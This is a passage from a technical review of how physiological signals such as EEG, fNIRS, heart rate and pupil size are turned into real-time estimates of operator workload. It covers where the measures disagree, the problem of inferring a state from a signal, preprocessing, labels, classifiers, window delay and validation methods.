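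Neubauer and colleagues relay a recommendation to record breathing whenever heart-rate variability matters. The value of breathing as a separate sign of workload is less clear. In an n-back experiment by Liu and colleagues, the best classifier combined EEG and fNIRS, and adding heart rate and respiration did not improve it significantly. Breathing is also hard to interpret in jobs that involve talking, because speech interrupts its rhythm.

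Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become more active. It has a slowly changing level, typically 2 to 20 microsiemens, and brief rises of 0.1 to 1 microsiemens that follow a stimulus. After peaking, a rise takes 2 to 10 seconds to lose half its height, so the responses to radar images ten seconds apart can overlap. Similar rises also occur one to three times a minute without an identifiable stimulus, so one brief rise in a thirty-second window is not evidence that the operator responded to a stimulus. The responses also fade as a stimulus becomes familiar, often after two to eight repetitions.

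EEG records the combined electrical activity of large groups of brain cells. Software divides the signal into frequency bands, including theta (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30). Theta power usually rises with memory demands, while alpha power usually falls. Some systems use the ratio of beta to the sum of alpha and theta as an index of engagement. But Neubauer and colleagues note that higher alpha can mean either that a person has stopped paying attention or that they are concentrating and shutting out distractions.

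EEG measures tiny voltages from the brain, which a blink or a clenched jaw can obscure. Kulkarni and Kuber (2026), in *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems*, reviewed 27 systems that sensed a person's state and responded to it. Nineteen used EEG, but only a handful removed artefacts while recording, and none had a cleaning method that its developers had tested under realistic noise. Dry electrodes, which need no gel, go on faster but make poorer contact through hair. None of the 27 studies ran the same software with both dry and gel electrodes, so how much accuracy is lost with dry ones is unknown.

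In fNIRS, a headband shines near-infrared light into the forehead and measures how much comes back. Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood absorb the light differently, so software can estimate changes in the blood supply to the front of the brain. The supply responds to brain activity over several seconds, and processing can add to the delay. *Mental workload assessment by monitoring brain, heart, and eye* (Mark, Curtin and colleagues, 2024) describes a set-up at Drexel University in which the headband took two readings a second. A filter combined 21 successive readings to remove changes faster than one cycle in ten seconds. The team analysed the data afterwards, but in live use the same filter would delay each value by about five seconds. Only two of Kulkarni and Kuber's 27 systems used fNIRS.

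### Sensitive measures that do not agree

If all these signals reflected one quantity called workload, people whose hearts respond strongly to a hard task should also show large changes in brain activity. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* with 150 people, a very large sample for this field. The participants supervised a simulated uncrewed ground vehicle in four scenarios. They looked for threatening figures in a video, changes in the symbols on a map, or both at once. The researchers recorded EEG, ECG, fNIRS, eye movements and the speed of blood flow to the brain, and asked participants to rate their workload.

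The duration of eye fixations and an EEG index distinguished one task from two. Other measures distinguished the video task from the map task but were less good at detecting the second task. For example, the map task lowered heart-rate variability and raised theta power and the oxygen supply to the front of the brain, but doing both tasks at once added little to these effects. Matthews and colleagues found no general workload factor, meaning no single quantity that would make the measures rise and fall together across people. Random noise can't easily explain this, because each measure gave consistent results for the same person. *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues, 2014) had reported several separate factors, each belonging to a single type of sensor.

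Measures that all respond to workload on average can still disagree about individuals. For example, a hard task might raise the heart rates of four operators by 8, 6, 1 and 1 beats a minute, and their theta power by 2, 4, 18 and 16%. Both averages rise, so both measures would usually be judged sensitive to workload. But a system with a threshold of five extra beats a minute would flag the first two operators, while one with a threshold of a 10% rise in theta would flag the other two. Because of such disagreements, Matthews and colleagues advise caution in using several measures to assess an individual operator.

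The choice of sensor can change which task appears hardest. In Mercado (2014), 81 people checked controls, watched gauges for changes and carried out responses in a simulated nuclear control room. They rated watching the gauges as the most demanding task, and the oxygen supply to the front of the brain was also highest then. But the EEG showed the most alpha and the least fast activity during that task, which suggests low demand. Heart rate and blood flow to the left side of the brain were highest while people checked the controls.

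There are at least two explanations. People may differ in which part of the body responds to effort, in which case a classifier trained separately for each person could still recover a single workload. Or "workload" may cover several processes, such as holding items in memory, moving the eyes between displays and keeping calm, that don't have to increase together. When Matthews and colleagues analysed each person's change from low to high workload, they found a possible effort factor that combined heart-rate variability with frontal oxygen supply. These two signals may therefore share something narrower than overall workload. The result also suggests that changes from a person's own baseline are more comparable across sensors than raw values.

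### Six sensors, six tasks and four weeks

Mark and colleagues compared more kinds of recording in fewer people. Twenty-three volunteers attended one laboratory session a week for four weeks. They wore an ECG, an ear clip that measures the pulse, electrodes around the eyes, an EEG cap and an fNIRS headband, while an eye tracker filmed their eyes. The six tasks covered working memory, vigilance, risk-taking, switching attention, situation awareness and stopping a response already under way. Each task had a low-load and a high-load condition. In the memory task, for example, people memorised the positions of five or seven targets on a radar screen, and in the situation awareness task they followed the instruments of one aircraft or three. Everyone did each task in three of the four sessions.

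Across the six tasks combined, features changed more often from one session to the next than between the two conditions.

| Recording | Features × tasks | Changed between sessions | Changed between low and high load |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 1,728 | 1,168 | 20 |
| fNIRS | 1,920 | 275 | 90 |
| Heart (ECG and ear clip) | 108 | 52 | 4 |
| Eyes (electrodes and tracker) | 66 | 32 | 8 |

The counts of significant results for EEG and fNIRS are corrected for the large number of tests, but those for the heart and eyes are not. With 108 uncorrected tests, about five would reach significance by chance, so the four significant results for the heart are no more than chance would produce. Ten of the twelve significant results for the heart and eyes also came from the vigilance task, where "low load" and "high load" were the first and second halves of the same five minutes. Those ten results may therefore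 show the effect of time on task. The conditions did affect people, since performance changed between them in all six tasks. A few minutes with seven targets instead of five may be too mild a strain to affect the heart, and 23 people may be too few to detect a small effect.

Mark and colleagues treat the changes between sessions as signs of growing skill, which is plausible because people also got faster. But the sessions were a week apart, so sleep, mood and the exact position of each electrode could have changed too. For the supervisor of the four aircraft, a value recorded last week may therefore be a poor baseline for today.

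Mark and colleagues also report that EEG and fNIRS accounted for more than 90% of the significant variation in the data, and they conclude that heart and eye signals play a marginal role. However, EEG and fNIRS supplied 384 of the 413 features in that analysis (93%), so their share of the variation roughly matches their share of the features. fNIRS did account for about half of the variation with only 39% of the features. But features can vary for reasons unrelated to workload, so a larger share of the variation doesn't show that a sensor is better at detecting workload.

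### From a signal back to a state

In most workload experiments, the researcher makes a task harder and observes a change in a signal, such as a rise in heart rate. A system that monitors an operator has to reason the other way, from a raised heart rate to a high workload, and Cacioppo and Tassinary argued in 1990 that the experimental result does not justify this inference. Neubauer and colleagues set out the possible relations between states and signals. One state may go with one signal or several, several states may share one signal or several, or there may be no link. A signal identifies a state by itself only if no other state produces it.

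None of the five signals in the first table clearly meets that condition. Stress, surprise and standing up all raise heart rate. Neubauer and colleagues write that it is nearly impossible to tell from a rise in skin conductance whether a person is paying attention, anxious or angry. The direction of a change can also be unreliable. In an unpublished experiment, Wohleber and colleagues raised the number of simulated drones one person controlled from two to six and cut the time available. Mental effort usually lowers heart-rate variability, but here it rose, possibly because people were working to control their emotions, which is associated with higher variability.

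How reliably a raised heart rate indicates high workload depends partly on how common high workload is. Suppose heart rate crosses a limit in 80% of the minutes when workload is high, and in 20% of all other minutes because of stress, surprise or movement. In a laboratory where workload is high half the time, every 100 minutes include 40 correct detections and 10 false alarms, so a heart rate above the limit means high workload 80% of the time. On a quiet shift where workload is high in only one minute in ten, every 100 minutes include 8 correct detections and 18 false alarms, so a heart rate above the same limit means high workload only 31% of the time.

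Information about the task can reduce this uncertainty. If three radar images arrived just before the heart rate rose, workload is the more likely cause. Vogl makes a similar point about pilots, for whom raised activity may be appropriate during a demanding approach but should be interpreted differently during long, uneventful monitoring.

### Fatigue or workload?

A system that confuses fatigue with workload can do the opposite of what the operator needs. For example, the pupil algorithm might take away the drowsy supervisor's remaining work. Neubauer and colleagues distinguish *active fatigue*, which follows long periods of high workload, from *passive fatigue*, which follows long periods of monotony. Both reduce performance, so a falling score does not show which kind of fatigue an operator has.

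*Combining EEG and eye-tracking for cognitive and physiological states monitoring* (Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 studies that recorded EEG and eye activity together. The first four rows of the table below follow that review, and the two heart rows draw mainly on Neubauer and colleagues.

| Signal | High workload | Fatigue | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta power | Rises | Rises | Rises |
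| Alpha power | Usually falls | Usually rises, but can fall after lost sleep | Rises |
| Pupil diameter | Wider | Narrower | No combined data |
| Share of time with eyes closed | No combined data | Rises | No combined data |
| Heart rate | Often rises | Falls | Rises |
| Heart-rate variability | Usually falls | Rises | Falls |

Theta power rises with workload, fatigue and stress, so it is a poor way to tell them apart. Pupil size helps separate workload from fatigue. Rising theta with widening pupils suggests workload, while rising theta with narrowing pupils suggests fatigue, provided the screen has not become brighter. Stress is harder to separate from workload because the heart responds similarly to both. The alpha result for stress is weak evidence because it comes from two experiments, with 10 and 8 people, that studied stress and fatigue together.

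On real shifts, operators can be in several of these states at once. If three radar images arrive when the operator is already tired, effort widens the pupils while fatigue narrows them, and the net change may be close to zero. Rivas-Vidal and colleagues point out that few researchers have induced several states in the same people, so most of the differences in the table come from comparing separate experiments. Training also matters. One study in their review found that US Air Force pilots' gaze patterns stayed largely the same under fatigue.

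Combining EEG with eye tracking gave the best classification in six of the nine studies in the review that tested each signal alone as well as both together. The combination made no difference in one study and was worse in two. Six of the nine appear below. All of them date from before November 2024.

| Task | People | Levels to tell apart | EEG alone | Eyes alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
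| Alertness in monotonous driving | 60 | 4 | 83% | 76% | 89% |
| Vigilance in a colour-word test | 9 | 2 | 92% | 77% | 97% |
| Workload in n-back tasks | 15 | 4 | 56% | 66% | 72% |
| Workload of control-room operators | 8 | 3 | 50% | 63% | 67% |
| Workload in mental arithmetic | 20 | 2 | 74% | 90% | 85% |
| Workload of pilots teamed with drones | 14 | 3 | 67% | 56% | 66% |

Where combining signals helped, the gain over the better single signal was four to six percentage points. With samples this small, a gain of that size could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated. In the arithmetic study, adding EEG made the results worse. Eye data alone already gave 90% accuracy, and the weaker EEG features probably gave the classifier more noise to fit. In the drone study, EEG alone did as well as EEG and eye tracking together. Few of the studies tested people whose data had not been used in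 training.

EEG was the better single signal for vigilance and eye tracking was usually better for workload, which supports combining them in systems that must monitor both states. This is a stronger reason to combine them than the few extra points of accuracy on any one state.

### When two channels agree for the wrong reason

Agreement between sensors should raise confidence only if they are unlikely to be wrong at the same time. Suppose heart rate and skin conductance each give a false alarm in 10% of windows. If the errors are independent, both give a false alarm in 1% of windows. But if a startling noise sets off both in 6% of windows, and their errors are otherwise independent, the false alarms coincide in about 6.2% of windows, even though each sensor's overall false-alarm rate is still 10%.

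A single cause often affects several signals at once. When an operator answers a radio call, speaking changes their breathing, which alters heart-rate variability, and their facial muscles add fast activity to the EEG. Vogl argues that, to limit this problem, a system should record which data its software repaired or filled in and give them less weight than clean measurements.

Two features from one sensor can be even less independent. Suppose an ECG has intervals averaging 900 milliseconds and an RMSSD of 42 milliseconds, and the software misses one spike in half a minute. Two intervals become one of 1,800 milliseconds. The average heart rate falls from about 67 to 65 beats per minute, while the RMSSD jumps to more than 230 milliseconds. A tired person is expected to have a slower heart rate with more variation, so a rule that requires both signs would detect fatigue because of a single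 missed spike.

A similar problem affects some studies that appear to validate these sensors. Seven of the studies that Rivas-Vidal and colleagues reviewed used one signal to define the state and another to detect it. In one, drivers were labelled as fatigued based on their EEG, and a classifier that used eye data matched those labels about 89% of the time. This shows that an eye tracker, which is easier to wear, can replace an EEG cap for this purpose. But the drivers may not have been tired, since something other than fatigue could have changed both signals.

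Designers can measure how independent two channels are. They could record low-workload operators talking, standing up, hearing an alarm or sitting in a warm room, and count how often both channels cross their limits together. If that happens much more often than expected from the channels' separate false-alarm rates, the second channel deserves less weight.

### Does a warning need a name?

A system may not need to know the operator's mental state, which would avoid the specificity problem. If certain signal changes regularly come before missed messages, the system can warn of a missed message without deciding whether the cause is workload, stress or fatigue. Vogl calls this approach "construct-light", and it requires developers to check predictions against later events rather than a label such as "high workload". The disagreement between measures that Matthews and colleagues found is less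 of a problem here, because measures that do not move together can each add information to a prediction.

Their vehicle experiment modestly supports this idea. Four ratings of workload and stress, together with heart-rate variability, fixation duration and beta power, explained about 40% of the differences between people in how accurately they spotted changes on the map. The three bodily measures added 8 percentage points to what the ratings explained. However, the analysis compared people's averages within one experiment, so it does not show that the signals can predict one person's next mistake. None of the bodily measures correlated with accuracy on the video task.

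The main reason to still name a state is that the remedy may depend on it. In *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, train drivers working simulated eight-hour shifts took more unnecessary actions when moderately fatigued, such as braking more than they had to, but mostly failed to act when extremely fatigued. A system might correctly predict that the supervisor of the four aircraft will miss the next fault message, but it would still need to determine whether the cause was overload or drowsiness before taking that message away.

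## How are the signals turned into an estimate in real time?

To decide whether to take over the fault messages, a system has to reduce thousands of raw readings to one estimate of workload while the radar images are still waiting. The table follows ten seconds of data from the supervisor of the four aircraft, just after three images arrived together. The numbers are invented, but most systems take similar steps.

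| Step | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronise | Puts all readings on one clock | 600 pupil readings, 14 heartbeats and 3 image arrivals, in order |
| Clean | Deletes the readings around one blink and corrects the rest for screen brightness | 576 pupil readings |
| Check for gaps | Compares the share that remains, 96%, with a minimum of 70% | Keeps the window |
| Compute features | Averages the pupil readings and counts the heartbeats | Pupil 4.3 mm, heart rate 84 |
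| Compare with baseline | Uses this operator's usual values, 4.0 ± 0.2 mm and 72 ± 6 beats | 1.5 and 2.0 standard deviations above baseline |
| Classify | Computes 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.2 and converts the score to a probability | 77% chance of high workload |
| Smooth | Averages this with the previous estimate, 35% | 56%, below a limit of 60% |

The smoothed estimate is under the limit, so nothing changes yet. If the next ten seconds also give 77%, the smoothed estimate rises to about 66% and the system reports high workload. By then the images have been waiting for 20 seconds.

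### Putting every sensor on one clock

Each device has its own clock, and a clock that runs 0.01% fast gains about a third of a second in an hour. Recordings from an eye tracker and a chest strap that start together therefore drift out of alignment over a shift. Many laboratories correct for this with the Lab Streaming Layer, software that lines up separate data streams on a shared clock. *Streaming P300 Acquisition and Statistical Signal Validation Across Five EEG Platforms* (2026) describes a system that uses it to match each flash on a screen to the nearest EEG reading within about 2 milliseconds. That is half the gap between readings at 250 a second, so the figure covers rounding error but not any delay inside the headset.

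Delays before the data reach the computer are harder to remove. In *EduGage* (2026), a dataset of people watching teaching videos, a laptop timestamped each packet of EEG data on arrival. The timestamps therefore include delays from Bluetooth, a phone relay and Wi-Fi, and the raw files contain no separate headset clock for correcting them.

How much a timing error matters depends on the feature. A 0.3-second delay in the heartbeat data misplaces only 3% of a ten-second window and barely changes the average heart rate. Subtracting the effect of light on the pupil is more sensitive to delay, because it compares the pupil with the brightness of the screen at the same moment.

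### Blinks, stray signals and gaps

A blink leaves a gap in the pupil data and also distorts the readings around it, because the tracker records a rapidly shrinking pupil as the lid closes and a rapidly growing one as it opens. Mathôt, Fabius and colleagues (2018), in *Safe and sensible preprocessing and baseline correction of pupil-size data*, recommend replacing the damaged readings with a smooth curve through four equally spaced points, two before the blink and two after it. If the damaged stretch lasts 200 milliseconds, the last point lies 200 milliseconds after its end, so a live system has to wait that long before it can make the repair.

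Jayawardena and colleagues dropped damaged readings from their real-time pupil index, along with the 100 milliseconds on either side, because filling them in would have required later data. Live use still requires a short delay, since software cannot know which readings precede a blink until the blink begins. Dropping readings also distorts an index that measures how fast the pupil changes, because the readings before and after the gap are treated as consecutive. If the pupil measures 4.0 mm before a 0.4-second gap and 4.1 mm after it, the true average rate is 0.25 mm per second, but at 300 readings a second the apparent rate is 30 mm per second. The index's filters smooth this jump but do not remove it.

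Filters can clean EEG using only past data. In *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*, Zhang, Yin and Wang (2017) recorded eye movements with a separate electrode while seven volunteers managed the air supply of a simulated space capsule. An adaptive filter used the three latest eye readings to predict how much of the eye signal had leaked into each scalp reading, and subtracted that amount. It kept adjusting its predictions based on past errors. At their settings, the weight of each error halved about every 0.14 seconds, so the filter could follow changes in the leak.

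Some data will still be missing. Mathôt and colleagues argue that gaps in pupil data need no repair if they are equally common in every condition and at every pupil size. With operators, the gaps can easily be uneven. If busy periods make the supervisor turn to a side screen where the tracker loses the eyes, most of the remaining readings come from calm moments, and their average understates the load.

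A live system needs a rule for withholding an estimate when its input is faulty. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (Szczepaniak, Harvey and Deligianni, 2025) tested a virtual-reality game that adjusted its difficulty to the player's estimated load. The study excluded three of 54 people because eye-tracking faults had led to invalid predictions. In the game, the faults only led to lost data, but in human-autonomy teaming an invalid estimate could lead the system to take a task away from an operator unnecessarily.

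### Features and a personal baseline

Computing features reduces each window of data to a smaller set of numbers. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a ten-second window held 5,000 readings from each of 11 EEG electrodes. The software reduced these to the power in five frequency bands per electrode, and adding heart rate gave 56 numbers. Zhang and colleagues chose ten seconds because short windows measure frequencies poorly. A window of T seconds can only distinguish frequencies at least 1/T Hz apart, which is 0.1 Hz for ten seconds and 1 Hz for one second. With a one-second window, the whole theta band covers only about four steps.

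The next step is to compare each feature with a baseline, usually as

z = (x − m) / s,

where x is the new value, m is the person's baseline average and s is how much their baseline values vary. Pupil researchers also use simpler corrections, which subtract the baseline from the new value or divide the new value by it. Division is riskier. Suppose an operator's pupil is really 4.0 mm at baseline and 4.2 mm under load, but a blink makes the software record a baseline of 0.4 mm. Division gives a rise of 950% instead of 5%, which is 190 times too large. Subtraction gives 3.8 mm instead of 0.2, which is 19 times too large. In a simulation by Mathôt and colleagues, blinks in the baselines of just two recordings out of 200 distorted the overall result, and division suffered more than subtraction. *PupEyes*, a software library for eye data, uses subtraction by default for this reason.

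The choice of baseline period matters as much as the formula. Zhang and colleagues used the average and spread of the whole session, which are not available until the session ends. If the load rises late in a shift, the whole-session average rises too, and the early windows look calmer than they would have at the time. Roques, Keriven Serpollet and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction*, subtracted each helicopter pilot's average during an easier hour-long flight, which a live system could also do. Szczepaniak and colleagues skipped the personal baseline and scaled every player's features by the averages of the people in the training data. This let the game start without calibration but did not account for natural differences in pupil size.

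### Where the labels come from

A classifier learns from windows that each come with the correct answer, called a *label*. No instrument measures workload directly, so researchers have to get the labels indirectly.

Researchers most often label the training data with the task difficulty that they set themselves. Russell (2005), in *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles*, trained a separate neural network for each operator of four simulated aircraft. The "high" label covered the time spent on difficult radar images, and the "low" label covered cruising and easy images. Labels like these take no extra effort to collect and exist for every second of data. But the model learns whatever differs between the conditions, whether or not it reflects mental effort. Operators had to scan a whole difficult image before marking any targets, whereas in an easy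 one they could mark targets as they found them. A network could therefore do well by detecting a long visual search. Szczepaniak and colleagues object similarly to studies that raise the load by adding a second task, since the classifier may learn to recognise the number of tasks. Labels based on taskload also treat a trainee and a veteran as equally loaded at the same task difficulty.

Self-reports allow for such differences. Roques and colleagues compared three sets of labels for the same flights in a realistic helicopter simulator. Pilots rated their workload aloud from 0 to 100 at key moments. After the harder flight, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and performance. Two professional pilots who had not flown the missions also predicted the questionnaire answers. They scored the model by AUC,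 the probability that it ranks a random high-load moment above a random low-load one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.836 with the spoken ratings, 0.733 with the pilots' questionnaires and 0.622 with the experts' predictions.

The experts' poor result suggests that task difficulty, even when professionals judge it, is a weak substitute for the pilot's own experience. The gap between the spoken ratings and the questionnaires is harder to interpret because their cut-offs differed. A spoken rating counted as high if it exceeded the 75th percentile of that pilot's ratings on the easier flight, whereas both questionnaires used a cut-off of 47.78 for every pilot, taken from earlier piloting studies. The personal cut-off may therefore explain part of the spoken ratings' advantage. Only seven pilots provided usable data.

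A model trained on self-reports also learns people's biases. In the virtual-reality game, players destroyed cubes and rated each 60-second level as too easy, just right or too difficult. They seemed to judge by the share of cubes they had destroyed, without fully allowing for how many had appeared.

Task performance can be used to label training data without interrupting the operator. Every ten seconds, Zhang and colleagues calculated how long the capsule's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature had stayed within their limits. A model trained on such labels learns how the body responds when the operator is losing control of the system. However, it may classify operators as comfortable when they are working harder to compensate, because their score stays good. One remedy, in line with Vogl's construct-light approach, is to label each window of data with performance over the following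 minute.

### Thresholds, boundaries and trees

A fixed threshold needs the least data. Aygun and colleagues' pupil algorithm sets its threshold from five minutes of one person's work and needs no labels from anyone else. But when a threshold uses only one signal, no other signal can correct its errors.

*Linear discriminant analysis* combines several features into one score, as in the "classify" row of the first table. Its weights are

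w = Σ⁻¹(μ_high − μ_low),

where μ_high and μ_low are the average feature values in each state, and Σ describes how the features vary together within a state. A feature gets more weight if its two averages are far apart, and less if it is noisy or repeats what another feature already shows. The method assumes that the features vary in the same way in both states, and its quadratic version drops that assumption. The main difficulty is estimating Σ. Two features need three numbers, while 43 features need 946, so a designer with a few hundred windows has to discard features first.

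*Logistic regression* also uses a weighted sum but chooses the weights to predict the probability of a state directly. It converts the score to a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which turns the score of 1.2 in the table into 77%.

A *support vector machine* finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two states. Only the windows closest to the boundary determine where it lies, so the method works fairly well with many features and few examples. A kernel function lets the boundary curve. Because workload at one moment is related to workload shortly before, Zhang and colleagues gave the classifier its own earlier outputs along with the current features, which they had reduced from 56 to 12. Trained separately for each volunteer, it distinguished five levels of load with about 80% accuracy in 2017. The drawback is that one wrong estimate can affect the next.

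Roques and colleagues trained many support vector machines, each on one feature, discarded those with an AUC below 0.6 and combined the rest. Flight experts can read the limit each one uses, which is hard with a large network. Because the model treats each feature separately, it can't represent interactions, such as a long fixation mattering only when the heart rate is also high. Its most useful features came from the pilots' controls. With only heart, breathing and eye data intact, the AUC was 0.699, compared with 0.763 for the control movements and 0.777 for the helicopter's motion. Designers who can already record operators' actions at the console should therefore check how much the body sensors add.

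A *random forest* can find such combinations. It builds hundreds of decision trees, each from a random selection of windows and features, and takes a vote. One tree might check whether the pupil is more than one standard deviation above baseline and, only if it is, whether fixations are short. Forests need little tuning but usually hundreds of labelled windows. Szczepaniak and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 48 people in which a forest reached 79%, and a 2022 study of drivers in which one reached 97.8%. The 2019 study used a fifth of its data as the test set. Such a split can put the same person's windows in both training and testing, which inflates the score.

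Regression predicts load as a number instead of a category, so a designer can set the limit later and see the load climbing before it crosses that limit. The labels must also be numbers, such as ratings from 0 to 100 or graded levels of difficulty. In a 2022 study of 57 people that Szczepaniak and colleagues also cite, models based on eye data accounted for 35 to 36% of the variation in load among people left out of training.

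### Neural networks, from 43 features to raw sequences

A basic *neural network* passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies an S-shaped function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels. The network can learn curved boundaries and combinations of features that nobody specified.

In the best-known early example, *Real-Time Assessment of Mental Workload Using Psychophysiological Measures and Artificial Neural Networks* (Wilson and Russell, 2003), neural networks classified workload live. The study recorded six channels of brain activity plus eye, heart and breathing signals from seven people as they worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of flight-like tasks, at two levels of difficulty. The networks were trained separately for each person and used 43 features. They correctly classified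 85% of the baseline data, 82% of the low-demand data and 86% of the high-demand data, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three states.

These scores were high for 2003, but they would still mean many errors on a shift. With one estimate every ten seconds and 82% accuracy, about 11 of the 60 estimates in ten quiet minutes would be wrong. Mistaking a quiet period for "baseline" would do little harm, but mistaking it for "high" could trigger unneeded help. Each of the seven people also had to provide training data for their own network.

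The choice of a neural network may not have mattered much. In *Operator Functional State Classification Using Multiple Psychophysiological Features*, another study from 2003, Wilson and Russell compared neural networks with a stepwise discriminant, a linear method that adds features one at a time. They used data from seven air traffic controllers, and the scores for each kind of difficulty ran from 84 to 88%, a narrow range for two different methods. The networks scored 90% when they used only their most useful features. Russell's later comparison used six operators and included support vector machines. The neural network beat the other classifiers in 58 to 80% of the comparisons, so a simpler method won a fair number of them.

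In *Window-Based Feature Engineering for Cognitive Workload Detection*, Hallam, Gayathri and colleagues (2025) computed eye features for each time window in COLET, a public dataset. They found that newer deep networks designed for tabular data outperformed traditional machine learning.

*Recurrent networks* process data in order and keep a memory from one step to the next, so they can distinguish a pupil that is widening from one that is shrinking through the same size. Szczepaniak and colleagues split each minute of play into four 15-second windows with 28 features each and fed them in sequence to an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with more than 50,000 adjustable weights. They had about 1,750 labelled minutes of training data, from 73 people who each played 24 levels, so they added synthetic examples and used several methods to stop the network from memorising the data. The network classified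 52.3% of levels correctly for people left out of training, and 36.7% when it ran live with new players and a partly new task.

*Convolutional networks* can work on the raw recording. They slide short patterns along the signal and learn which patterns matter, so nobody has to choose the features. For Zhang and colleagues' electrodes, the input would be 55,000 numbers per window instead of 56. A network that has to learn to detect theta waves generally needs far more recordings than one that is given theta power directly, and few operator studies have more than a few dozen participants.

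### An index built from each person's own markers

Teo and colleagues (2020) instead dealt with the shortage of data by using the same rule for everyone and letting the measures differ between people. This fits the finding that load may strongly affect one person's heart and another person's brain activity.

One system starts with 26 measures from EEG, heartbeat, blood flow and oxygen supply in the brain, and the eyes. Each person first works under a low load and a high load. The measures that shift by at least half a standard deviation between the two become that person's *markers*. The system then compares each new stretch of work with the original low load. The workload index is the share of markers that again make the same large shift, and the system reports high workload when the index reaches 0.62.

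The table shows an invented operator with four markers. Shifts are in standard deviations from the low-load condition.

| Marker | Shift in calibration | Shift now | Same large shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rate variability | −0.9 | −0.7 | Yes |
| Time between heartbeats | −0.8 | −0.6 | Yes |
| Theta power at the front of the head | +0.7 | +0.9 | Yes |
| Blood flow to the left side of the brain | +0.6 | +0.1 | No |

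Three of the four markers have shifted again, so the index is 0.75 and the system provides help. If only theta power had shifted, the index would be 0.25 and the system would do nothing. Which markers shifted also suggests what kind of help to offer. For example, an operator whose eye measures shift most may need relief from visual work.

The same cut-off is stricter for some operators than for others, because the index can take only a few values. Suppose chance alone makes each marker shift in 30% of windows, independently of the others. An operator with one marker then gets a false alarm in 30% of windows. With three markers, at least two have to shift, which happens in about 22% of windows. With four markers, at least three have to shift, which happens in about 8%.

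The cut-off also seems to produce more missed detections than false alarms. When people were doing two tasks at once, about half of the index values were below 0.57, so a cut-off of 0.62 would miss at least half of those periods. With random numbers as input, 90% of the values were below 0.50, so few would have triggered the aid. A system that rarely interrupts may still be useful, and a later robot experiment used this index as its trigger. However, an index below 0.62 is weak evidence that the operator is coping.

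The index carried over to new participants and a slightly different pair of tasks, as long as the high load still came from doing two tasks at once. It worked less well when the researchers raised the load by making events arrive faster. That is a serious limit for the supervisor of the four aircraft, because markers from a calibration that added fault messages to the radar images might not shift when the images just come more often.

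### The price of a long window

Longer windows usually give steadier features, but they delay the estimate. Russell tried windows from 1 to 20 seconds and found that windows of five seconds or more gave better classification. Russell used five-second windows, each overlapping the previous one by four seconds, to update the estimate every second. Even with this overlap, a sudden rise in load takes about five seconds to fill a window.

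The table shows how long a lasting rise in load takes to fill a window. The exact time depends on when the rise begins between two updates.

| System | Data behind each estimate | New estimate | Time to fill a window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | 5 seconds | Every second | 5 to 6 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 seconds | Every 10 seconds | 10 to 20 seconds |
| Szczepaniak and colleagues | 60 seconds, in four parts | After each level | 60 seconds |
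| Teo and colleagues | 2 minutes | Every 30 seconds | 2 to 2.5 minutes |

A system may respond before the window is full if the change is large. But a half-minute burst of radar images makes up only a quarter of the data in a two-minute window. A marker that normally shifts by one standard deviation would move the average by only 0.25 standard deviations, which would not count as large. The marker would have to shift by two standard deviations for the burst to register.

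Computing time is usually a minor part of the delay. Szczepaniak and colleagues' system produced an estimate within half a second of receiving its data, but the data took a minute to collect. *Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation* reports a delay of less than 50 milliseconds between the end of an EEG window and the system's action, with a new window every 100 milliseconds.

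Very frequent estimates tend to flicker. In that EEG system, neighbouring windows received the same class 94.5% of the time, which the paper presents as evidence of stability. At ten estimates a second, however, the class still changes about every two seconds. Fault messages that appeared and disappeared at that rate would leave an operator worse off than no help. Smoothing prevents this but adds delay. Jayawardena and colleagues averaged their pupil index over one or two seconds, which is short compared with the windows in the table.

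Some common methods cannot be used during a task because they need data that have not been recorded yet. These include whole-session baselines, filters that run forwards and then backwards through a recording, and gap-filling that copies a later value into an earlier gap. Roques and colleagues' windows began 40 seconds before each spoken rating and ended 10 seconds after it, so a live version would estimate the pilot's state at least 10 seconds late. A network that processes its sequence in both directions, as Szczepaniak and colleagues' does, can be used online if the whole sequence has already been recorded.

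Developers can find steps that wrongly use later readings before anyone relies on the system by replaying a recording to the software one reading at a time, as Jayawardena and colleagues did with their index. If the replayed estimates differ from those computed on the complete file, some step uses later readings.

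## How accurate are the estimates for a new person, day or task?

A system that uses only past readings can still be wrong about an operator it has never recorded. How well a published accuracy score applies to that operator depends on how the developers tested the classifier.

In a *random split*, developers cut all the recordings into windows, shuffle them, train on about 80% and test on the rest, so everyone in the test has also supplied training data. In a *later-session test*, they train on a person's earlier recording and test on a later one, ideally from another day. In a *cross-participant test*, they test on people whose data played no part in training, often by leaving out each person in turn. In a *cross-task test*, they train on one task and test on another. Scores usually drop from each test to the next because the training and test data have less in common each time.

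Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, ran three of these tests on similar data. A webcam filmed 72 students as they did four flight-like tasks at once, at three levels of difficulty. Software tracked their head, eye, eyelid and mouth movements, and random forests used these to estimate the difficulty level. For comparison, other forests used only each student's speed and accuracy on the tasks. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

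| Test | Face and eye movement | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of windows | 85% | 55% |
| Train on short early blocks, test on later long ones | 37% | 48% |
| New person | 43% | 51% |

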